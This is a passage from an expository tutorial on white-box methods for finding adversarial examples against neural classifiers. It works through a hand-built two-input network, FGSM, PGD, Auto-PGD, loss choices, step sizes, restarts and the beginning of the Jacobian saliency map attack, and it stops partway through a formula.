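# Finding adversarial examples with gradients, Jacobian saliency maps, optimisation and constraint solvers: what each method assumes

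## What is being searched for and what the searcher may know

An adversarial example is an input that a trained model misclassifies, even though it is close to one the model classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. The network had labelled the originals correctly, but it labelled every altered one an ostrich. The idea is older than the term, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points to demonstrations on spam filters in 2004.

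Small random changes to an input rarely change a classifier's answer. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes chosen to cause errors, with a standard deviation about one sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to zero. The team suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits, so they have to be searched for. When the model's internals are open to inspection, four families of methods can do this. They follow the slope of an error measure, map which input features matter most, directly minimise the distance to the original input, or translate the network into constraints for a solver. Papers usually call such a search an attack and the searcher an adversary, even when the searcher is an engineer testing her own model.

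### A network small enough to work by hand

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input's features, and returns one of several classes. For a greyscale photograph the features are the brightnesses of the pixels, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network computes the class in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds fixed offsets (biases), and usually passes the results through an activation function. A common one is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network returns the class with the largest logit.

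Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.6)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
logit A = h2
logit B = 8·h1 + 0.4
```

The example network has hand-picked weights, not trained ones, so that the four families of methods behave differently on it while the arithmetic stays easy. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) also explains its method on an example network, which has two inputs and was trained to compute the logical AND.

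At the input (0.5, 0.5), h1 is ReLU(−0.1) = 0 and h2 is 1, so the logits are 1 for A and 0.4 for B, and the network returns A. We assume that A is the correct class there and everywhere near it. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 0.6. If the margin is negative, the network misclassifies the input.

Logits can be any numbers. To turn them into probabilities, networks apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

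```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))
```

Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B from the logits 1 and 0.4. It never changes which class comes first. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on an input. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is about 0.44 at the input (0.5, 0.5) and would approach zero if the network were certain of A. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas many searches for adversarial examples hold the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise it.

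To know which way to push, a searcher needs derivatives. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each input feature, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Jacobian holds more: it is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every feature. For the logits at (0.5, 0.5) it reads:

| | change in x1 | change in x2 |
|---|---|---|
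| logit A | 1 | 1 |
| logit B | 0 | 0 |

The gradient and the Jacobian describe the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. In this network, that neighbourhood ends at x1 = 0.6. Up to that point, h1 is off and logit B stays constant. Beyond it, h1 turns on and the bottom row of the table becomes 8 and 0.

The other ReLU never switches, because x1 + x2 cannot be negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. So the margin over the whole square has just two pieces:

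```
x1 ≤ 0.6:   margin = x1 + x2 − 0.4
x1 > 0.6:   margin = 4.4 − 7·x1 + x2
```

| input | logit A | logit B | margin | class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A |
| (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | B |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | A |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 3.6 | −2.1 | B |

From (0.5, 0.5), the margin decreases gradually toward the corner where both inputs are zero, and near that corner it becomes negative, which puts the input in class B. As x1 increases from the same point, the margin first rises a little, peaks at x1 = 0.6, and then falls seven times as steeply as it rose. There is a second region of class B on that side, where the margin is again negative.

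### How close, and which wrong class

The definition of an adversarial example does not specify how to measure "close". If x is the original input and x′ is the changed one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three commonly used measures of its size. The L0 distance is the number of features that changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature, however many others changed.

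An input that is nearer than another under one of these measures may not be nearer under a different one. In the small network, (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) both belong to class B, and both are 0.5 away from (0.5, 0.5) in L-infinity distance. The first is closer in L2 distance, at 0.5 against about 0.71, and in L0 distance, because it changes one feature and the other changes two. A method built for one distance can therefore look poor when scored by another.

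Which distance to use depends on the data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends considering L0 where features are binary, and notes that for malware the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still does its damage. For images, the three distances are imperfect measures of what a person would notice. Using them assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same. If the budget is large enough for a searcher to redraw a 3 as an 8, a "misclassified" result is not evidence that the classifier made an error.

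x′ must also be a possible input. A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so searches on images keep every feature of x′ between 0 and 1. For the small network, x′ must stay on the square.

A search may accept any wrong class or insist on a particular one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, writes the two conditions in the way that has become standard. With f(x′) for the class that the model returns, y for the correct class and t for a class of the searcher's choosing, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) has:

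```
untargeted:   f(x′) ≠ y
targeted:     f(x′) = t
```

With only two classes, targeted and untargeted search are the same. With ten, an untargeted search can end in whichever of the nine wrong classes is easiest to reach. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted search as a more efficient but often less accurate version of running nine targeted searches and keeping the result closest to the original input. They report targeted results for the easiest target, the hardest, and one picked at random. A success rate for targeted search is hard to interpret without knowing which of these was used. Papernot and colleagues also list a weaker goal, lowering the model's confidence in its answer, which does not by itself produce an adversarial example under the definition used here.

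Papers also differ on whether the model must classify the original input correctly. Carlini and colleagues mention that some authors count x′ as adversarial whenever its class differs from that of x. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, a fifth of the inputs need no change, and counting them as successes at distance zero lowers the average distance and makes any method look better.

### Two ways to pose the problem

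A fixed-budget search sets a distance ε in advance and looks for the worst input within it:

```
maximise    L(x + δ, y)
subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε   and   x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ
```

Here L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen distance, and n is the number of features. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this form central because they wanted to train networks against the worst input within the budget.

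A minimum-distance search sets no budget and asks how little change is enough:

```
minimise    ‖δ‖
subject to  f(x + δ) ≠ y   (or f(x + δ) = t)   and   x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ
```

This is the older form for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues posed it with the L2 distance and a target class, and noted that the exact answer is hard to compute in general and may not be unique.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between raising the model's loss and keeping the perturbation small, since a higher loss tends to require a larger perturbation. A fixed-budget search therefore typically uses its whole budget and returns an input that the model misclassifies by a wide margin, while a good minimum-distance search returns one that only just crosses into the other class.

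A fixed-budget search run over many inputs yields a success rate at one value of ε. A minimum-distance search yields a distance for each input, which people usually summarise by the median, the budget at which the search succeeds on half the inputs. The distances are more informative because they also give the success rate at every budget. To find an input's distance with a fixed-budget search, one has to repeat the search with smaller and smaller ε until it stops succeeding.

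The first form maximises the loss, although the searcher wants a wrong class. With more than two classes, a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two others 0.30 each. The classification is right, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. At another input, the correct class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, so the classification is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A searcher who kept only the input with the highest loss would discard the adversarial example. The margin avoids this problem because it is below zero exactly when the model is wrong.

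### What a find proves, and what a failure does not

Suppose that a search on the small network returns (1, 0.5), and running the network once confirms that the class is B. The nearest adversarial example to (0.5, 0.5) is then at most 0.5 away in L2 distance. It may be much nearer, but the bound is certain no matter how the input was found, even if it was a lucky guess. This is what Carlini and Wagner mean when they say that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness.

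If a heuristic search finds no adversarial example within some distance ε, one may still exist. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, call it invalid to infer that none exists, because doing so "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier." A single input can prove that an adversarial example exists, but ruling them out requires a proof that covers every input within ε, not just the few hundred that a search might visit.

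Many trials without a failure are weaker evidence that a system never fails than one might hope. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A directed search is much better than random trials, but in principle it can also miss failures that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The search reached similar losses each time, but they acknowledged that an isolated input with a far higher loss might still exist.

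Failed searches have often misled people in practice. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) examined thirteen published defences, which are methods meant to make a network resist adversarial examples. They modified each network so that adversarial examples were sure to exist, then ran the search used in the defence's original evaluation. In eleven of the thirteen cases, the search was too weak to pass this test. The defences were not a random sample, so the result doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that relying on a weak search is an easy mistake to make and one that gets through peer review.

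Failing to find an adversarial example proves that none exists only if the search is exhaustive. Testing every image individually is infeasible, because even a 784-pixel image with only black or white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits. A program can still cover them all by analysing whole regions of inputs at once. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a complete verifier as one that supplies a counterexample whenever the model is not robust within ε. Given enough time, such a verifier returns either a misclassified input or a proof that there is none within ε.

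Programs that use less computation prove only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and this bound may be far too cautious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a loose certificate can fail to prove robustness even when the model is robust. The true distance lies between the proven bound and the distance to the closest adversarial example found, and this interval can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two on ten handwritten digits. The proven bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances that a gradient search reached, except on networks trained to make such proofs easier.

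### What the searcher may know

All of this takes for granted that the searcher can compute the network's outputs, and often its derivatives. Papernot and colleagues ranked searchers by what they have to work with, roughly from the strongest position to the weakest:

| Level of access | What the searcher has |
|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The training set, the training algorithm and its loss function, and the complete network |
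| Architecture | The complete network, without the training data |
| Training data | A dataset drawn from the same distribution as the original one, and no knowledge of the network's design |
| Oracle (query access) | The ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs |
| Samples | A collection of inputs with their outputs, and no way to choose the inputs |

Papernot and colleagues define "architecture" in this table to include the values of the weights and biases. Most people now use the word only for a network's design, meaning the number and kind of layers and how they are connected. The saliency-map method of Papernot and colleagues assumes the second level, so a reader who takes "architecture" in its usual sense will think the method requires far less knowledge than it does. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, list parameters and architecture separately, which avoids the confusion.

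The meaning of "white-box" also varies. NIST defines it in one place as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and in its discussion of adversarial examples as full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. This report uses the narrower meaning because the architecture and weights are enough to compute the model's outputs and derivatives without the training data.

Carlini and colleagues defend assuming that the searcher has full knowledge of the model by arguing that a model that withstands such a searcher also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. A searcher with only data or queries can still train a substitute model and search it for adversarial examples.

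For the two-input network, white-box access means having the four lines of its definition, including the numbers. Someone who knew only its design, without the numbers, would know that two ReLUs feed two logits, but not that one ReLU switches on at x1 = 0.6 or that its output is multiplied by a weight of 8.

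## Following the gradient of the loss within a fixed budget

A fixed-budget search looks for the input with the highest loss within distance ε of the original. Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible for a large network, but close to any one input the loss is approximately linear, and the maximum of a linear function within distance ε can be found with one line of algebra. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this approximation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to derive the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and takes one step.

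### One step along the sign of the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original input x. For a small perturbation δ,

```
L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_n·δ_n
```

Under L-infinity distance, each δ_i can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever the other features do, so the searcher can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term g_i·δ_i is largest when δ_i has the full size ε and the same sign as g_i. That gives the method:

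```
x′ = x + ε · sign(g)
```

Here sign(g) replaces every positive derivative with 1 and every negative one with −1, and leaves zeros alone. A feature with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative, because L∞ distance measures only the largest change to any feature, and moving the others just as far doesn't increase it. Under L2 distance, all the features share one budget, and the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

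Small changes add up when there are many features. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the sign step raises it by ε·m·n, although no single feature moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With 784 pixels and weights of equal size, changing each pixel by +ε or −ε at random typically moves the score √784 = 28 times less than the sign step does.

For logistic regression, which turns one weighted sum into a probability, the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within ε increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly, which would explain why a method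 that assumes linearity works on them.

In the two-input network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the probability of B times the difference between the two rows of the Jacobian. At (0.5, 0.5) this is 0.354 · ((0, 0) − (1, 1)), or about (−0.354, −0.354). Both components are negative, so with ε = 0.2 the method moves to (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is 0.2 and the network still returns A. The margin along this diagonal is 0.6 − 2ε, so the method succeeds only when ε exceeds 0.3.

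Yet there are adversarial examples within 0.2 of the original, such as (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is −0.2. Any budget above 0.175 allows such a point, so for budgets between 0.175 and 0.3 the method moves away from examples that exist. It does so because the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect the ReLU that switches on at x1 = 0.6. The linear approximation is accurate along this step, since both logits are exactly linear from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.3).

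On real networks the gradient also changes along the way, so one long step can overshoot. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the method on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 2 halved the classifier's accuracy, and raising ε to 32 hardly lowered it further. Accuracy fell to nearly zero only as ε approached 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

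### Several smaller steps

The remedy in the same paper is the basic iterative method:

```
x_0     = x
x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )
```

The search starts at the original input. Each step computes the gradient at the current point and moves each feature by α. If a feature is then more than ε from its original value or outside the range of possible values, the clip function returns it to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8, which is just enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget and move back.

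Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard. (It climbs the loss; the "descent" is on the loss with its sign reversed.) It adds a random start:

```
1  δ = a random perturbation, each δ_i between −ε and ε
2  repeat T times:
3      g = gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
4      δ = δ + α · sign(g)
5      cut each δ_i back to the range from −ε to ε
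6      cut each feature of x + δ back to the range from 0 to 1
7      if f(x + δ) ≠ y, return x + δ
8  return "nothing found"
```

"Projection" means moving back to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity distance, lines 5 and 6 do this by clipping. For L2 distance, line 4 follows the gradient rather than its sign, and line 5 instead shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

Many programs lack the check in line 7. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that the standard implementations in three popular libraries run all T steps without checking whether they have already succeeded. Cinà and colleagues add that many implementations return only the last point, which need not be the best one they visited. They can therefore find an adversarial example and then lose it, because a later point can have a higher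 loss and still be classified correctly.

The random start matters on the small network. With ε = 0.2, the search covers the square in which both features lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Where the run starts | Signs of the loss gradient | Where it heads | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 below 0.6 | (−, −) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 |
| x1 above 0.6 | (+, −) | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.2 |

From (0.65, 0.6), for example, steps of 0.05 lead to (0.70, 0.55), then (0.70, 0.50), where the two logits are equal, and then (0.70, 0.45), which the network classifies as B. From the original input, with steps of the same size, the point reaches (0.3, 0.3) after four steps and stays there.

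A uniform random start has x1 above 0.6 one time in four, so at least one of ten independent restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. Without gradient steps, ten random points would include an adversarial example only about 16% of the time, because the misclassified part of the square is a thin triangle covering 1/56 of its area. Gradient steps therefore increase the share of starting points that succeed from 1/56 to 1/4, but a run that starts with x1 below 0.6 still fails.

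Every method in this family assumes that the loss slopes upward from the starting point towards a misclassified region inside the budget. These methods cannot find a region if the loss dips between it and the starting point, or if the loss around the region is so flat that the gradient is zero.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had three complaints about PGD. The user has to pick a step size, and the result depends heavily on it. The search proceeds in the same way whether it has 20 steps to spend or 1,000. And it carries on regardless when it has stopped making progress. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves only the number of steps to the user. After an ordinary first step, each update has two parts:

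```
z       = P( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )
x_(k+1) = P( x_k + 0.75·(z − x_k) + 0.25·(x_k − x_(k−1)) )
```

P is the projection and η is the current step size. The first line is a plain PGD step. The second line moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum term keeps some of the earlier direction when the gradient flips back and forth.

The step size η starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. The algorithm decides whether to halve η at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the previous checkpoint left η unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found so far. The search therefore explores the whole region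 first and then refines the best point it has found.

On the small network, Auto-PGD still needs a random start with x1 above 0.6, just as PGD does. From (0.5, 0.5), the first step of 0.4 ends at (0.3, 0.3) after projection. The gradient and the momentum both still point outward there, and halving the step changes nothing.

Auto-PGD's gains over PGD on published defences are consistent but modest. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks built to resist L-infinity perturbations. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly where the largest step size, 2ε, worked best. Croce and Hein attribute those cases to gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them.

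Doldo and colleagues report the opposite, with plain PGD often beating Auto-PGD, but one of their numbers is hard to believe. They report 69.35% accuracy for a well-known network under Auto-PGD with five restarts. Croce and Hein had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 61.74% with 100 steps, slightly below the 62.0% that plain PGD reaches in Doldo and colleagues' comparison. Doldo and colleagues probably set something up badly in their Auto-PGD runs.

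### Which loss to climb

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is a poor guide when the network is very confident. Its gradient weights the derivatives of the logits by probabilities:

```
∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i·∇z_i
```

As p_y approaches 1, every weight in this formula approaches zero. Multiplying both logits of the small network by 200 changes no input's class, but it raises the margin at (0.5, 0.5) to 120 and lowers the probability of B to about 10⁻⁵². The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use cannot represent a value that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the search never moves.

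Croce and Hein tested a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier's computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

One alternative is the negative of the margin, a loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced. Confidence alone does not flatten it, although its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

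```
DLR = −( z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )
```

The numerator is the margin, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 200 leaves the loss at −0.5.

The formula requires at least three classes, so it does not apply to the two-input network. Changing the loss would not have helped there either. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which rises whenever the margin falls, so the cross-entropy and margin losses give the same gradient signs and the same steps, unless rounding changes the gradient.

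Over the 43 networks, Croce and Hein measured the average robust accuracy, meaning the percentage of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the search finds no adversarial example. A lower figure means a stronger search:

| | Cross-entropy | Negative margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

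Replacing cross-entropy with another loss gained four to five and a half percentage points, while replacing the best fixed step size with Auto-PGD gained one or two. Someone with time to improve only one setting should probably start with the loss. DLR is a safer replacement than the negative margin, which was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

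### Whether to aim at a particular class

An untargeted search raises the loss of the correct class. A targeted search lowers the loss of the target class t, which reverses the sign of the step:

```
x_(t+1) = clip( x_t − α · sign(∇L(x_t, t)) )
```

(The subscript t counts steps, while the t in the loss is the target.) Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. On ImageNet, an untargeted search may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another, and they wanted more interesting mistakes, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane.

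Choosing a target class is useful even when any misclassification will do. Each target sends the search in a different direction, whereas random restarts of an untargeted search may all move towards the same nearby class. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and compared this with five restarts of the untargeted version. The targeted runs were stronger in 35 of 36 cases on colour photographs, in one case by 12.5 points, though some of this advantage may be due to having nine runs instead of five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted search usually did slightly better.

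The untargeted search still takes less computation than the targeted one. Croce and Hein kept an untargeted cross-entropy run in AutoAttack, their ensemble of four searches, partly because it worked best on networks that behave randomly.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps T must be chosen together, because a feature can move by at most α·T. A search that starts from the original input can reach the edge of the budget only if α·T is at least ε. A random start may lie at the opposite edge, in which case α·T must be at least 2ε.

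Ignoring this can make ten steps weaker than one. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, had published a result in which PGD did less damage than the fast gradient sign method to a network that detects phishing and intrusions, and reviewers found that odd. They then varied the step size, always with ten steps, for budgets up to 0.3. On the intrusion data, the average accuracy over all budgets was:

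| Search | Step size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.005 | 0.776 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.01 | 0.761 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.02 | 0.724 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.05 | 0.679 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.10 | 0.674 |

Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the effect to clipping at small budgets and consider it specific to tabular data with rescaled features. The number and size of the steps explain it better. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, so the search never got near the edge of that budget, which the one-step method reaches immediately. The same would happen with images.

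Steps can also be too long. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, includes ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. It measures an attack's success by how much a detector's ability to separate real from generated images declines. Success was 64.8% with steps of 0.01, 57.6% with steps of 0.03, and 40.1% with steps of 0.05, which are longer than the whole budget. When the budget doubled, 0.03 became the best of the three. The benchmark builds its adversarial images on some detectors and tests them on another, so these scores depend on both the quality of the search and how well its results carry over. Copying a fixed step size from a paper with a different budget is risky.

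A fixed step size of ε/4, a quarter of the budget, is a common compromise. In the comparison on 43 networks, it gave the strongest search more often than any other fixed step size. Crossing from one edge of the budget to the other takes eight steps at this size, so a run of 20 leaves some room for changes of direction.

Beyond that, more steps soon stop helping. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 52.23% robust accuracy after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500, and treats the small difference as a sign that the search is working properly. The difference does show that the runs had settled, but not that they had settled in the right place. A run on the small network settles in the wrong place, at (0.3, 0.3), and would end there after 500 steps just as it does after four.

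Doldo and colleagues found that the later steps of a PGD run with a fixed step size often cycle between the same few points on the edge of the budget, because one step overshoots and the next comes back. PGD from a given point is deterministic, so once a run returns exactly to an earlier point, it repeats itself until the steps run out. Stopping each run at the first repeat left the accuracy figures identical and cut the number of steps by about 90% on most ImageNet networks. On two other networks, almost no runs repeated themselves within 1,000 steps, and the saving was under 2%.

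On all twelve networks, the median successful run took two or three steps, so the inputs on which PGD fails take the most computation in an evaluation. Stopping a run at a repeat frees its remaining steps for something else, such as another start.

### Restarts

If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of R independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. Restarts work well when p is moderate, as on the small network, but badly when it is tiny. For p = 0.01, ten restarts find an adversarial example about 10% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 300 restarts.

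Mądry and colleagues tested both settings on a network for handwritten digits that they had trained to resist PGD. The robust accuracies with ε = 0.3 were:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Here restarts helped more than longer runs but took far more computation. Longer runs may have helped partly because they can move farther from the starting point. Forty steps of the specified size, 0.01, cover 0.4, which is less than the distance from one edge of the budget to the other.

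Random restarts often help only slightly on newer networks. Doldo and colleagues jumped to a new random start whenever a run began to cycle. On seven networks for small colour photographs, this lowered robust accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models with two designs of attention, the mechanism that lets parts of an image influence one another. Using three random starts raised the success rates, but the same design remained more vulnerable. A few restarts may therefore have little effect on how models rank but still change the reported figures.

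It makes sense to vary the attack settings and see whether the result changes. For example, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with five restarts and 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, using it as a diagnostic alongside AutoAttack rather than as the main test.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step runs with a budget of 0.1 on two small networks that classify pictures of clothing, one trained to resist a budget of 0.1 and the other 0.2. The average loss rose in nearly the same way on both. This is to be expected, because their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.1 were also similar, at 73% and 75%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not show robustness, but bases this on the networks' robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which were 8% and 68%.

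The finding on gradient directions is more convincing. At the start of a run, successive gradients were closely aligned on one network (an average cosine of 0.76, where 1 means the same direction) and barely aligned on the other (0.20), although both networks were about equally robust at that budget. Steady gradients therefore do not reliably indicate how robust a model is.

### Is any gradient search much better than PGD?

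Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to the best that a first-order search, which uses only the loss and its gradient, can do. Their main evidence was that 100,000 restarts per image reached similar losses, even though the runs ended at different peaks. These peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss was lower on the straight lines between them. If PGD reaches similar losses from so many starting points, another method that follows the same gradients will probably not find a much higher loss. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and conjectured that a network that resists it resists all first-order searches.

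The argument rests on experiments with the cross-entropy loss of a few networks that classify digits and small photographs. It also assumes that any local maximum much higher than those PGD finds would be equally hard for other gradient methods to find. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Their PGD-trained networks also withstood the other attacks they tried.

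The conjecture has held up fairly well for those networks. They had reported 47.04% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it and measured 44.04%. On digits, AutoAttack lowered the figure from 89.62% to 88.50%, and the most effective of its four searches on that network used no gradients.

It does not extend to networks in general. Another CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. Both searches are first-order, but they maximise different losses. This network's resistance to cross-entropy PGD therefore did not mean that it resisted all gradient searches, though the result does not refute a conjecture about methods that maximise the same loss.

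*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides newer but indirect evidence on the peaks. It describes 1,000 runs of a local search on each image, and for many images the runs ended with different losses and perturbation sizes. This search changes randomly chosen pixel values one at a time and uses no gradients, so it may get stuck where PGD would not.

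Similar peak heights also don't guarantee that one start is enough, because a small difference in loss can separate a right answer from a wrong one. In the table of restarts above, 20 starts found errors that a single start missed, even though the network was of the kind that supports the argument. In the two-input network, the loss is 0.60 at (0.3, 0.3) and 0.80 at (0.7, 0.3), and the class changes at a loss of 0.69.

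## Choosing a few features to change with a Jacobian saliency map

A step along the sign of the gradient changes nearly every feature by a small amount. That suits photographs, but someone disguising a malicious program may be able to change only a few of its features, while changing those completely. L0 distance, the number of features changed, is the natural measure here. Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) to keep that number low. It scores features by how much changing them would help reach a chosen class, changes the highest-scoring ones, and repeats until the network returns that class.

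### The derivatives of every output

JSMA starts from the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues compute in the order in which the network computes its outputs, one layer at a time:

```
∂H_k/∂x_i = f′(W_k · H_(k−1) + b_k) × ( W_k · ∂H_(k−1)/∂x_i )
```

H_k is the list of outputs of layer k, W_k and b_k are the layer's weights and biases, and f′ is the slope of its activation function. The calculation starts at the input, where each feature has a derivative of 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the others. For the two-input network at (0.5, 0.5), it gives:

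| | change in x1 | change in x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 (ReLU off, slope 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 (ReLU on, slope 1) | 1 | 1 |
| logit A = h2 | 1 | 1 |
| logit B = 8·h1 + 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A loss gradient holds less information than the Jacobian. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out that by the chain rule every loss gradient is the Jacobian multiplied by the derivatives of the loss. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with weights that depend on the choice of loss. The individual rows show how a feature affects the target class and, separately, how it affects the other classes.

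Sheatsley and colleagues estimate the computation needed for the full Jacobian as the number of features times the number of classes, and list JSMA among the methods that require it. But as the formulas below show, the basic targeted version uses only the gradient of the target's logit and the gradient of the sum of all the other logits. Standard software computes each of these in one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes.

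### Scoring features, and why in pairs

Write a_i for the derivative of the target class's output with respect to feature i, and b_i for the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The saliency map gives each feature a score, with one formula for increasing the feature and another for decreasing it:

```
to increase x_i:   S_i = 0             if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0
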